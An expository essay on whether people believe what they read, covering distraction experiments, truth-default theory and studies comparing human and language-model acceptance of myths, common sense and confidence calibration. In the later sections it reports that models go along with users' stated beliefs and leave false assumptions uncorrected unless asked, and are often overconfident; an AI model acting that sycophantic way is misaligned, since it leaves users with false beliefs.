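What people remember about twyrins has no consequences, so Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone studied whether people act on statements clearly marked as false, in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the crime seem worse in one report and milder in the other. Digits crawled across the screen, and half the participants had to watch for the number 5 while they read the false statements. All participants then recommended a prison term.

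*Read the Sequences*, an online collection of essays on rationality, reports the average prison sentences participants recommended. Undistracted participants recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 years when they made it seem milder. Distracted participants recommended 5.83 years when the false statements made the crime seem milder and nearly twice as long when they made it seem worse. They also misremembered more of the false statements as true than undistracted participants did.

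Their memory for true statements was no worse than the undistracted group's, which looks like the same one-sided effect as with the twyrins. But Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, point out that participants had to search for digits only during the false statements. Nothing distracted them from the true ones, so either theory would predict normal memory for them. The prison sentences are better evidence than the memory test because they show people using information that they had good reason to ignore.

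### Mandelbaum's stronger version

These experiments concern a few kinds of statement that people read while distracted. In *Thinking is Believing* (2014), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum extends the thesis to every thought. He argues that the human mind cannot think of a statement without immediately believing it, whether the person reads it, hears it or merely imagines it. On this view, anyone who considers the idea that clouds are made of cotton candy believes that they are, to use an example from *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bongiorno, 2021).

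Mandelbaum's version has three parts. People cannot consider a statement before believing it. Accepting and rejecting use different mental systems, so tiredness or distraction affects them differently. And acceptance is passive, while rejection takes effort and comes only after a person already has the belief. If he is right, nobody weighs a claim from a neutral starting point. At best, people undo beliefs they acquired by considering the claim.

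Mandelbaum answers the objection that people know they don't believe in cotton-candy clouds by arguing that people often cannot observe their own beliefs. He treats belief as a matter of degree, and holds that considering a statement raises a person's confidence in it to a level that would generally affect her behaviour. He leaves it to future experiments to measure that level. He also thinks that people can hold contradictory beliefs. Bongiorno explains this by saying that memory consists of separate fragments, so a person can believe a statement in one fragment and its opposite in another. She can then sincerely deny something that she also believes.

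A warning beforehand may not prevent the belief from forming. Mandelbaum cites a 1985 experiment in which participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told them in advance that the feedback they would get after each attempt would be false, but participants' later estimates of how often they had been right still followed it. Peters (2017), in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, offers less dramatic explanations. The participants may have forgotten to apply the warning, or the fast pace of the task may have left them too little mental energy to do so.

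Mandelbaum's claim covers every statement, so a single clear exception would refute it. But an exception is hard to find if people can hold a belief weakly, without noticing it and while denying it. Asking people what they believe is then not enough, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs such as errors and reaction times.

### Rejecting a claim without effort

The argument from distraction rests on the premise that rejecting a claim takes effort. The students who learned about twyrins knew nothing that would help them reject a false sentence, so they had to remember its label. By contrast, most claims outside the laboratory are about things people already know something about.

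In 2009 Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann repeated Gilbert's experiment with real statements, including some that contradict strong beliefs, such as "Soft soap is edible". According to Peters, distraction did not lead participants to accept these falsehoods. This result alone proves little, because a participant might have accepted the sentence while distracted, then used what she knew about soap to reject it when the test question came.

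To check whether participants were working out the answers only during the test, Richter and colleagues added new statements to it and varied how long participants had to answer. Someone who works out an answer during the test should do worse with less time. Participants with less time did worse on new statements, but their performance dropped much less on statements from the learning phase. This suggests that they had already rejected the falsehoods when they first saw them, despite the distraction.

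In a further experiment, participants saw three words one after another, each for between 300 and 600 milliseconds, and had to decide whether the third was spelled correctly. Together the words made a true or false sentence, but its truth was irrelevant to the task, so participants had no reason to spend effort on judging it. They were still faster and more accurate when the right response was "correct" after a true sentence or "incorrect" after a false one. They seem to have rejected false sentences automatically, and this interfered with their spelling decisions.

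These experiments don't rule out that participants believed each false sentence for a fraction of a second before rejecting it. But defenders of default acceptance who argue this can no longer use distraction as evidence when the topic is familiar. If distraction doesn't stop people from rejecting a claim, it can't show that they accepted it first.

Repetition can make a falsehood more believable even to people who know better, which may seem to conflict with these results. Part of the explanation may be how firmly people hold the relevant belief. Someone who can name the largest ocean when asked may still be less sure of the answer than of the fact that soap is not food.

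### False statements that carry information

Distraction may also impair memory for falsehoods for a reason unrelated to belief. A student who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor still has almost no idea what a twyrin is, so she can only remember the sentence together with the label "false". If a distracting tone makes her lose the label, only the sentence remains. But if she learns that a man does *not* own a television, she can picture an unusual, perhaps bookish man and remember that image instead.

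Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this explanation with 20 students. Each student saw faces with statements about the person shown, marked as true or false, and sometimes had to classify a tone as high or low immediately afterwards. A separate group had rated how informative each statement would be about a person if it were true and if it were false. For example, "This person owns a television" is informative when false, while "This person drinks tea for breakfast" is not very informative whether true or false.

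Hasson and colleagues obtained Gilbert's result for statements that were uninformative when false, with the tone impairing memory for falsity but not for truth. The tone had no such one-sided effect for statements that were informative when false. The group of 20 was small, but the difference between the two kinds of statement was statistically clear (p = 0.005 in the analysis by participants).

This limits the fourth step of Gilbert's argument to one kind of statement, and the crime reports don't show that it applies to other kinds. Hasson and colleagues note that, for those reports, Gilbert's team deliberately chose false statements that readers could not turn into true ones by negating them.

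If Hasson and colleagues are right, telling people what is true should help more than only telling them that something is false. A listener who hears "The meeting is not on Tuesday" may remember "Tuesday" and forget the "not", while "The meeting is on Thursday" gives her the correct day to remember.

### Statements left unjudged

Hasson and colleagues also examined whether people believed statements whose truth they did not yet know. This tests default acceptance more directly because, under the Spinozan account, people treat a statement they have not yet assessed exactly like one they have judged true.

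Sixteen students saw a face with a statement such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best". The screen marked the statement as true, marked it as false, or left this open until later. A string of letters then appeared for a quarter of a second, and the students decided whether it was an English word. People recognise a word faster when they have a related idea in mind, so someone who believes the statement should recognise "optimist" quickly.

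| What the students knew about the statement | Average time to recognise the related word |
|---|---|
| It was true | 626 milliseconds |
| Not yet known | 698 milliseconds |
| It was false | 721 milliseconds |

Students took 72 milliseconds longer after an unjudged statement than after one marked true, and their times were much closer to those after false statements. Gilbert's version of the theory implies that they represented unjudged statements as true, so they should have been about as fast after these as after statements marked true.

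Mandelbaum's version is harder to test this way, since he doesn't claim that people believe an unjudged statement as firmly as one they know to be true. A weak belief might speed up recognition only a little, and Hasson and colleagues couldn't have detected this because they didn't measure how fast the students were without any related statement. Their result is good evidence against Gilbert's claim that people represent an unjudged statement just as they do a true one, but weaker evidence against the claim that considering a statement makes people slightly more confident in it.

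### What distraction does to the mind

Peters questions whether distraction exposes an earlier stage of thought, since the distraction itself could cause the acceptance. People might understand a statement without taking a position on it, and switch to accepting claims only when their minds are overloaded. Distracted participants would then accept false statements, as Gilbert found, but undistracted people would not accept a statement until they had judged it.

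People who are too distracted to evaluate claims may accept all of them. That doesn't show that, when they can concentrate, they accept each claim first and then reject the ones they find to be false.

The same doubt applies to the glark experiment. The students had no second task, but they had to read quickly, and time pressure can also use up mental energy. Defending the argument would require showing that people accept claims even when they are neither distracted nor in a hurry.

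Pantazi and colleagues looked for this with an audio version of the crime reports. Their 74 participants, first-year psychology students in Brussels, heard one speaker read true statements and another read false ones, and knew which speaker was which. Half of them also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir* ("to have"). Both groups judged a criminal more harshly when the false statements made his crime seem worse than when they made it seem milder. The difference was about half a standard deviation (0.48 for those who counted, 0.57 for those who did not). A later experiment, with written reports much like Gilbert's, also found no evidence that distraction changed the effect.

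This finding counts against the argument from distraction, because people who had the resources to reject the falsehoods let them affect their judgment just as much as distracted people did. But it is also evidence of a stronger truth bias than Gilbert reported. Pantazi and colleagues think that a coherent story makes false statements harder to set aside, and they found less truth bias when they presented the statements as a list. Most experiments that found evidence against default acceptance, including those of Hasson and of Richter, used separate statements, so they may underestimate how much people accept from continuous text, such as a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs.

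Participants could give a harsher sentence without believing the false details, because a gruesome detail can make people angry at the accused even if they are sure it is untrue. But the memory tests suggest that belief, or at least confusion about what was true, accounts for some of the effect.

### Replications and replies

Later attempts to repeat Gilbert's experiments have not settled the dispute. Bongiorno assumes default acceptance for the sake of argument, but reports that Nadarevic and Erdfelder got very different results from similar experiments in 2019. He also mentions that Asp and colleagues have defended the theory in unpublished work.

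Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, continue to defend the view that people accept claims by default. They hold that people accept a thought just by having it, without any further mechanism. Rejection depends on a separate system that checks whether a claim is plausible, whether its source is reliable and whether it fits what the person already believes. In their evolutionary explanation, creatures could safely accept whatever they saw because perception is nearly always accurate. Our ancestors needed a way to reject information only once they began to rely on what others told them, and the system for doing so developed as an optional addition.

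Porot and Mandelbaum grant that people in a sceptical frame of mind seem able to reject claims quickly. This brings their view closer to Richter's findings, although they still describe rejection as effortful and liable to fail when people are distracted. They think people reject claims this way mostly when they expect an attack on their beliefs, and may do so worryingly rarely.

Processing fluency explains the illusory truth effect without default acceptance, and it fits the evidence better than the idea that exposure alone causes belief. Proponents of default acceptance also count the effect as evidence for their view, because they consider exposure alone the simplest explanation.

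Together, the experiments give little support to the claim that people believe every statement they understand. They give better support to the more modest claim that people find it harder to discard false information than to take it in, especially when they know nothing about the subject, when the correction gives them nothing to put in its place, or when the falsehood is part of a story. People could have this difficulty even if they don't always start by believing what they understand.

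### Presuming that speakers are honest

The thesis about trust comes from *truth-default theory*, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed to explain why people are poor at catching liars. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, write that under this theory people assume others are honest because deception is rare and mostly the work of a few prolific liars. The theory also holds that most people lie only when the truth would keep them from getting something they want. Listeners therefore become suspicious only when something strongly prompts them to, such as a hidden motive, an inconsistency or a warning from a third party.

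In a 2006 meta-analysis, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people distinguish lies from truths with about 54% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Loconte and colleagues add that experience, such as police work, doesn't significantly improve detection. Structured methods of interviewing and analysing statements can raise accuracy to around 70%.

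It may seem strange that evolution or experience would leave people so bad at this. The rarity of lies offers an answer. Let *h* be the share of statements that are honest. If people keep the detection rates that Bond and DePaulo found, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.61\,h + 0.47\,(1-h)$$

In a typical experiment, half the statements are lies, so *h* is 0.5 and accuracy is 54%. If 95% of statements are honest, as may be realistic among friends or colleagues, accuracy rises to about 60%, but a person who trusts everybody is right 95% of the time. Trying to spot lies would do her more harm than good, unless missing one has very serious consequences.

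The calculation also shows that whether judges have a truth bias depends on how many of the statements are honest. When half are honest, these judges call 57% of all statements honest, which is too many. If 95% were honest, they would call only about 61% honest, which is far too few. But as Levine's theory predicts, people probably become more trusting outside the laboratory, where nobody has told them to look for lies.

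His defence of trust therefore holds only where lies are rare. It also doesn't cover errors, since a listener who correctly judges a speaker to be honest will still adopt the speaker's false belief when the speaker is mistaken.

### Whether people are gullible

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier denies that people are gullible. Mercier (2017) complains that the claim that they are is widespread in journals and textbooks, and gives the twyrin paper as an example. Porot and Mandelbaum describe the reasoning he shares with other theorists of *epistemic vigilance*, the capacity to screen what others say. Communication exposes people to liars and to speakers who don't know what they are talking about. If our ancestors had believed everything they heard, listening would have harmed them, and they would have stopped. Human minds must therefore have evolved ways to check both speakers and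 claims.

Mercier supports this with cases where one would most expect people to be gullible. He finds little evidence that propaganda, brainwashing, advertising, fake news or rumours persuade people as easily as many suppose. Porot and Mandelbaum accept that people have a system for rejecting claims, but deny that it explains belief as a whole. They think vigilance theorists neglect the mechanisms by which repetition and distraction affect what people believe.

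Mercier and Levine disagree less than they seem to. Mercier expects people to check a claim against what they already know, and Levine expects them to become suspicious when something seems wrong. Both would expect Anna to doubt a stranger who says that the station has moved to the Moon, but to accept a plausible statement from somebody with no apparent reason to lie, because checking it would turn up nothing wrong. This vigilance protects people well from absurd claims and obvious manipulation but poorly from plausible errors by a speaker who seems helpful, and many false statements by chatbots are errors of that kind.

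### Truth bias in language models

Language models can have a truth bias too, which matters when developers use them to judge statements. David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock reported in 2024 that the chatbots they tested were more truth-biased than people. But in 2025, Markowitz and Levine found that a model could label most statements as lies when they came from interrogations. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the setting, so a developer using a current model as a judge would have to measure its bias on statements whose truth is already known. Tests with lies also measure something different from tests with factual errors, since a model might classify every speaker as sincere and still flag a wrong date.

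Computer programs trained to detect lies do better than people on some sets of statements. Loconte and colleagues describe earlier work in which such programs reached up to 77% accuracy on interview transcripts, compared with 55% for untrained judges and 59% for experts. Accuracy varies a lot between studies, and programs trained on one kind of statement often do poorly on another.

Even an accurate program helps only if people follow its verdicts. Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people statements about events such as car accidents and operations, some of which contained lies, together with the verdicts of a fictitious AI lie detector. The detector was right 89% of the time for half the participants and 54% of the time for the other half. Participants followed the accurate detector more. But the more confident the detector was, the further they departed from its verdicts, especially when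 it classified a statement as a lie. Their involvement either worsened the results or made no difference.

Some of this may come from participants preferring moderate ratings, which would put them further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But that cannot explain why they resisted accusations in particular. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people presume honesty, dislike the social cost of calling someone a liar and overestimate their own skill at detecting lies. It is unclear whether people are equally reluctant to mark a chatbot's answer as false, since doing so doesn't require accusing a person of anything.

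### Consequences for speakers, judges and listeners

If default acceptance is true in Gilbert's form, people who answer questions while tired or busy would be more likely to repeat falsehoods they have just read, including those in the questions themselves. A human baseline from a hurried online quiz would then make people look less truthful than one from a quiet room, even if the participants had the same education. If only the thesis about trust is true, the test conditions matter less and people's sources matter more. People who are mostly honest pass on what they heard from sources they trusted, so a baseline partly measures how reliable those sources were.

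If people accept claims by default, a tired judge would miss false answers more often than he would fault true ones, and the false-statement rates he reports would be too low. Such errors can even reverse a ranking if he catches false answers more easily from one source than from another. In a hypothetical example, an AI system answers 30% of questions falsely and people answer 20% falsely. A judge who catches half of the system's false answers and four fifths of the people's will report 15% for the system and 16% for the people, wrongly ranking the system as more truthful.

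The experiments suggest when judges might accept a false claim, even if people don't accept claims by default. Judges can reject a popular myth from their own knowledge, as Richter's participants rejected the claim about soap. An invented court case or scientific paper is more like "twyrin", the unfamiliar word in the experiments. Judges know nothing about it, and learning that it doesn't exist doesn't tell them which cases or papers do. A list of correct answers would help them more with the myth than with the invented source, which they have to look up. The presumption of honesty should be less of a problem, because an instruction to look for errors gives judges a reason to be suspicious.

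If people accept claims by default, even a reader who knows that an answer is unreliable will believe it at first and must then make an effort to reject it. Neil Levy and Mandelbaum concluded in 2014 that people who know this about themselves have a duty to consider which claims they expose themselves to. Peters doubts that such a duty follows, even if belief is automatic.

Trusting people is reasonable because they seldom lie, but a chatbot's sincerity, if it has any, does not guarantee that its answers are true. People become suspicious when they notice signs of lying, such as a hidden motive. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine may show none of these signs, so a user who relies on them will have no reason to check the answer.

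## Ordinary people answering from memory

Most people who compare a chatbot with "a human" probably picture an ordinary adult answering without looking anything up. Popular misconceptions suit this baseline because nearly everyone has heard them and has some opinion about them. Two recent studies compared people with language models on such misconceptions. In one, students believed two to eight times as many psychology myths as the models did, but in the other, the models reportedly made more mistakes about autism than the public did.

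### Fifty myths about psychology

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four language models 50 statements from a 2009 book by the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues. The statements all count as false, including "Handwriting reveals our personality traits" and "Our eyes emit light that causes us to see". Each model had to begin with "True" or "False" and then explain. Answering "True" counted as believing the myth, and replies without a clear verdict went into a separate category.

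Koopman and Zuccon took their human figures from a 2024 study in which Elizabeth Meinz and colleagues asked 150 psychology students about the same myths.

| Respondents | Myths believed |
|---|---|
| Junior psychology students | 63% |
| Senior psychology students | 51% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 8% |
| Llama 4 17B (Meta) | 8% |

The gap is too large for a few odd items to explain. GPT-4o, the worst-performing model, marked 12 of the 50 myths as true, while the average senior student believed about 25.

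A list of only false statements cannot separate knowledge from a habit of answering "false". A respondent who rejected every statement without reading it would get a perfect score. People who say "true" when unsure lose marks for that habit as well as for what they don't know. Including a few dozen true statements would have shown how much of the gap in scores came from knowledge.

Some of the 50 are also debatable. The list includes "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people" and "Criminal profiling helps solve cases". Someone who agrees with the first, taking it to mean that labels sometimes do harm, is hardly wrong. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models' training data may contain more text refuting these myths than supporting them. If so, the models could do well on a famous list of myths and still accept errors that nobody has debunked.

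The models' answers also varied with the user's apparent opinion. They generally accepted the most myths when the prompt began "I truly believe" and the fewest when it began "I'm very sceptical of". Koopman and Zuccon then gave each model a short passage arguing that the myth was true. With the passage, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51%, GPT-4o 41% and Llama 4 only 4%. Llama 3.3 therefore accepted a slightly higher share than the junior students, but the students had not been given a persuasive passage.

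### Twenty-eight statements about autism

In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) report the opposite result. They gave 28 statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to three models. Eighteen statements were myths, such as "They do not respond to affection", and ten were facts, such as "Routines can help autistic people feel safe". Two of the facts appeared twice as a check on consistency. Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as agreement.

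| Respondents | Reported error rate |
|---|---|
| People | 36.2% |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% |
| Claude | 44.1% |
| Gemini | 48.7% |
| Average of the three models | 44.8% |

People reportedly did significantly better on 18 items, especially those about the feelings and social abilities of autistic people. The models did better on claims that scientists have plainly refuted, such as that screen use causes autism. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel attribute people's advantage to experience, because a person can befriend someone autistic and see that a stereotype is wrong, while a language model has only text to go on. Some 19.7% of their participants had a close relationship with someone with autism.

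The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of .0048 suggests. That value is one-sided, so it counts only differences in one direction. A one-sided test is appropriate when researchers have predicted the direction in advance, but Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel describe the result as contrary to expectations. The two-sided value is .0096, which is still small, but both values depend on the number of answers tested. If each model answered each statement once, there were only 84 model answers. Comparing those with 4,984 human answers gives a two-sided p-value of about .10, which most researchers would not call significant.

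A more serious problem is that the published item results for people do not give 36.2%. On average, participants agreed with 22% of the myths and failed to agree with 28% of the facts, so they were wrong on about 24% of the 26 different statements. Their average agreement with all the statements, true and false together, was 37%, which is close to 36.2%.

Agreement would be a very misleading measure of error here, because agreeing with a fact is correct. Someone who accepted all ten facts and rejected all 18 myths would agree with 10 of 28 statements and so have an "error rate" of 36%. Now take a model that accepts every fact and 14% of the myths:

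$$\text{average agreement} = \frac{10 \times 1.00 + 18 \times 0.14}{28} \approx 0.45$$

This is the models' reported error rate, yet such a model would accept fewer myths than the participants, who accepted 22%. The verdict would therefore wrongly favor the participants.

The paper doesn't show whether this happened, because it gives item-by-item results only for people, but the procedure it describes is consistent with it. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel recorded the models' answers as percentages of agreement, averaged them and compared the overall means. They mention no step that scores agreement with a true statement as correct. Unless the models' individual answers show otherwise, the study is poor evidence that people know more about autism than language models do.

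### What could explain the disagreement

Suppose that the autism result survives such a check. The two studies still differ in so many ways that both could be right.

How often people accept myths clearly depends on which myths they are shown. Participants in Spain accepted 22% of the autism myths, while the students accepted 51% to 63% of the psychological myths. Only 37% of the Spanish participants believed the most popular autism myth, that autism makes people react unpredictably. Lilienfeld's list consists of widespread beliefs, whereas the autism list contains blunt generalisations such as "All autistic people are the same", which most people can reject without knowing anything about autism. The groups of people also differed, so these data cannot show how much of the gap comes from the statements. Measuring that would require giving both lists to the same people.

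The results of a third study, on myths about the brain and learning, agree with Koopman and Zuccon's, at least when the questions are direct. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues gave 20 such myths to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0. (This is Eileen Richter, not the Richter of the soap experiment.) The models wrongly accepted 26% to 27% of the myths, while most earlier surveys of educators had found rates between 40% and 60%. Teachers are especially likely to accept the claim that pupils learn better when lessons match their preferred "learning style". In the survey that supplied most of the statements, 93% of British and 96% of Dutch teachers accepted it.

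#### Wording and answer format

Surveys of misconceptions give inconsistent results. Across studies, between 28% and 71% of students have endorsed claims such as "Psychiatric hospital admissions increase during a full moon." In one survey, 77% of students agreed that most people use only 10% of their potential brain power. When other researchers asked students to choose the percentage themselves, the answers ranged from 5% to 90%. Many of the 77% may therefore have had no belief about the number and agreed because it sounded plausible.

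Hughes, Lyddy and Kaplan, in *The Impact of Language and Response Format on Student Endorsement*, tested how much a questionnaire's wording and response format affect whether students endorse misconceptions. They randomly assigned 404 undergraduates in Europe and North America to four versions of a questionnaire with 30 misconceptions. Two versions offered "true", "false" and "unsure", and the other two had a 7-point scale with "unsure" in the middle. The wording also differed. Some students, for example, read "Eyewitness testimony is usually reliable", while others read that it "is a highly accurate and reliable method for identifying criminal suspects".

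| Version | Misconceptions that students accepted |
|---|---|
| True, false or unsure; precise wording | 31–43% |
| 7-point scale; ambiguous wording | 47–59% |

The lower figure in each range comes from the European university and the higher one from the North American university. At both universities, the less favourable questionnaire added 16 percentage points, about the same as the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini on the psychological myths. The ambiguous statements were often also weaker claims, so agreeing with them may have been less of a mistake. Koopman and Zuccon's statements are mostly short and loosely worded, like the ambiguous ones here, which probably raised the students' rates and may have raised the models' rates too.

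This experiment helps to rule out the rating scale as an explanation for the low human error rate in the autism study. Hughes and colleagues found that people accept more misconceptions when they use a rating scale than when they choose between "true", "false" and "unsure". Unless a 5-point scale works quite differently from a 7-point one, the Spanish participants in the autism study did well despite the scale.

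Bensley and Lilienfeld (2015) argue that many tests of misconceptions have had methodological flaws and untested measurement properties, and that researchers have chosen the misconceptions ad hoc. These problems make it hard to estimate how common any particular misconception is. The criticism is especially relevant here because Koopman and Zuccon based their comparison on Lilienfeld's own list. Bensley and Lilienfeld built a new test and found that two samples of psychology students, 162 and 173 people, answered its items in very similar proportions. This consistency is reassuring about the test, but it is weak evidence about people who don't study psychology.

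#### The option of not knowing

Students in Hughes and colleagues' experiment were unsure about 11% to 25% of the misconceptions, depending on the version. If they had been forced to choose, some would have guessed "true", raising their false-statement rate without changing their beliefs.

Koopman and Zuccon told the models to choose between true and false. Participants in the autism study could choose the middle of the scale, which counted as not believing the myth, and this makes people look better in the comparison. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel do not report how often participants chose the midpoint. If they chose it for 20% of the myths, and half of those answers would have become agreement under a forced choice, they would have accepted 32% of the myths instead of 22%, which is still far below the psychology students' rate.

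Eileen Richter and colleagues offered the models a "do not know" option, then removed those answers before calculating error rates. There were only 64, so including them in the total as abstentions would lower the models' error rates by about two percentage points. The same exclusion could matter much more for people. Teachers who abstain on 20% of the statements and are wrong on half of the rest give wrong answers on 40% of all the statements, but their error rate would be 50% once the abstentions were removed.

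#### Who the people were

Neither study used a representative sample of ordinary people. The students were studying the subject they were tested on. The Spanish participants were recruited through social media, university networks and personal contacts, and nearly 89% of them had a university degree.

The evidence is mixed on whether training in psychology helps students reject misconceptions about it. In Hughes and colleagues' experiment, third-year psychology students rejected more misconceptions than any other group, while first-year psychology students did no better than students of other subjects. Gaze (2014), in *Popular psychological myths*, likewise found that psychology majors endorsed fewer myths than students with less coursework. But the British Psychological Society reports a survey in which neither education nor experience with psychology made a detectable difference. About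 two thirds of the participants in that survey thought it was probably or definitely true that letter reversal is the defining feature of dyslexia.

Koopman and Zuccon also mention a 2014 study by Adrian Furnham and David Hughes, in which 829 people believed 43% of the same 50 myths. GPT-4o's lead over this broader group is 19 points, compared with 39 over the junior students. The models still do better than all three human groups. But those groups believed 43%, 51% and 63% of the myths, so the choice of human group affects the comparison more than the choice between the best and the worst model.

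The participants' personal contact with autism is the explanation that Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel favour, and simple arithmetic sets a limit on it. Take the published error rates at face value, and suppose that the 19.7% with a close relationship made no errors at all. The error rate among everybody else would then be

$$\frac{36.2\%}{1 - 0.197} \approx 45\%$$

which is practically the same as the models' average. Personal contact could therefore explain the entire gap only if those participants were perfect. If they made half as many errors as the others, the others' rate would be about 40%, still below the models' 44.8%. Comparing the two groups of participants directly would settle the matter, and the researchers have the data to do it.

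#### Which models, and how the questions reached them

Averaging over models does not explain the conflict, because even the worst model in the psychology study outscored the senior students, while even the best one in the autism study reportedly scored below the public. A weaker set of models in one study does not explain it either. Google's Gemini tied for the best score on psychology and had the worst on autism, though the version may not have been the same. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel name their models only as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, two years before they collected their data. None of the models in the three studies is among the newest today, so the results are better evidence about how such comparisons work than about current models.

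The form of the question alone, by contrast, can reverse the result. Most teachers would ask a chatbot for teaching ideas for their "visual learners" rather than ask whether learning styles exist. Eileen Richter and colleagues rewrote each brain myth as a request of this kind and counted an error whenever the model failed to point out the mistaken assumption.

| How the model met the myth | Error rate across the three models |
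|---|---|
| As a statement to judge | 26–27% |
| As an assumption in a user's question | 51–66% |
| The same question, with a request to correct unsupported assumptions | 14–24% |

The models could therefore correct most of these myths but often did so only when asked. Asking only for an answer based on scientific evidence helped much less. The researchers attribute the problem to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user's beliefs.

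The educators' 40% to 60% comes from judging statements, not answering the rewritten questions, so it isn't enough to conclude that people and models are equally untruthful in practice. If a colleague asked for ideas for visual learners, a teacher might well just supply some, particularly since more than nine in ten of the surveyed teachers believed in learning styles. A model that suggests colourful diagrams also may not have stated anything false. It has left a false belief in place, which concerns broad truthfulness more than the false-statement rate.

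Framing might also explain a high error rate in the autism study, but this can't be tested without the exact prompts and replies. The researchers report sending each statement through the companies' programming interfaces and converting the responses into percentages of agreement, but they don't explain how they did the conversion. A long, qualified reply to "They do not adapt to changes" might be hard to express as a percentage.

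### Agreeing with most people and being right

Another large comparison of models with ordinary people had no answer key. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used 4,407 short statements that 2,046 Americans had rated on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would agree. The researchers asked 35 language models the same questions.

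A respondent's *consensus* score is the share of statements on which she sides with the human majority. Her *awareness* score is the share on which she correctly predicts that majority, whatever her own view. Her overall score for common sense is the geometric mean of the two:

$$\text{common sense} = \sqrt{\text{consensus} \times \text{awareness}}$$

By this measure, 25 of the 35 models scored below the median participant. The best, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of participants. Claude 3 Opus, then one of the leading models, scored higher than only about a third.

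The score rewards agreement with other people, even on falsehoods, so this result is not evidence that most models are less truthful than the average American. If the majority is wrong about a share *w* of the statements, a respondent who is always right and knows what everybody else thinks has a consensus of 1 − *w* and an awareness of 1, so her score is √(1 − *w*). If the majority is wrong about a fifth of the statements, she gets 89%. Someone who shares every popular error and knows that others share it gets 100%. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat human falsehoods, would rank the first respondent higher.

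Many of the statements have no correct answer. Raters classified 2,805 of the 4,407 as opinions, and some are sayings, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Twelve of the 21 people who rated that saying agreed with it. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but correctly predicted that most people would agree, so it lost marks for consensus and gained them for awareness. Nearly all the models scored significantly higher when Nguyen and colleagues counted only factual statements, so opinions and figures of speech account for part of their low ranking.

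People also had a slight advantage because the participants' own majority defined the right answer. Each statement had about 23 raters, so each person's vote affected the standard by which she was judged. Nguyen and colleagues report that the results hold under another formula designed to avoid this.

People differed considerably, and this is the finding most relevant to human baselines. The researchers repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and calculated how strongly each half agreed on each statement. The halves' scores correlated at only 0.60. Reporting "human performance" as a single number hides this variation, and an answer key based on the views of a few ordinary people may partly depend on who was asked.

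An answer key based on popular opinion can contain popular misconceptions, just as a judge can believe them. If British teachers had voted on the key for the brain myths, 93% would have marked a model wrong for correctly rejecting learning styles.

### How sure people and models are

People often say how sure they are of an answer. A speaker who is wrong half the time does much less damage if she says she is 50% sure than if she claims to be certain. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The usual measure of overconfidence is average confidence minus that share.

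*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) compared people with chatbots on the same questions. In one of its studies, both made predictions about American professional football and stated their confidence. ChatGPT was well calibrated, with a difference between confidence and accuracy of only 0.06 standard deviations. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, was overconfident by 0.71, and people were slightly underconfident, by 0.10. Bard's gap was barely statistically significant, while the much smaller human gap was clearly significant, which suggests that the study had far fewer chatbot runs than human participants.

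Although people and chatbots were well calibrated on average, their confidence was a poor guide to which predictions were right. Cash and colleagues measured this with a statistic called gamma, which is calculated from pairs of predictions by the same speaker, one right and one wrong. Leaving out ties, gamma is the share of pairs in which the speaker was more confident about the right prediction, minus the share in which the speaker was more confident about the wrong one. It was between 0.05 and 0.24 for people and chatbots, with no significant difference between them. Even at 0.24, the right prediction gets the higher confidence in only 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance, so a listener would gain little by believing only the confident predictions of either.

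Football results are hard for anyone to predict, so this is weak evidence about confidence in myths, where a person can be certain and wrong. The research continued over two years with updated versions of several chatbots. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that the models were detectably overconfident throughout, so ChatGPT's good result on football was not typical.

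Tests of newer models suggest that question difficulty is a large part of the explanation. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to 11 models. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the *hard–easy effect*. No people took part in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the effect is the same size in models as in people.

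Imprecise confidence alone can produce the effect. If a speaker has only a rough sense of how hard each question is, her confidence varies less than her accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

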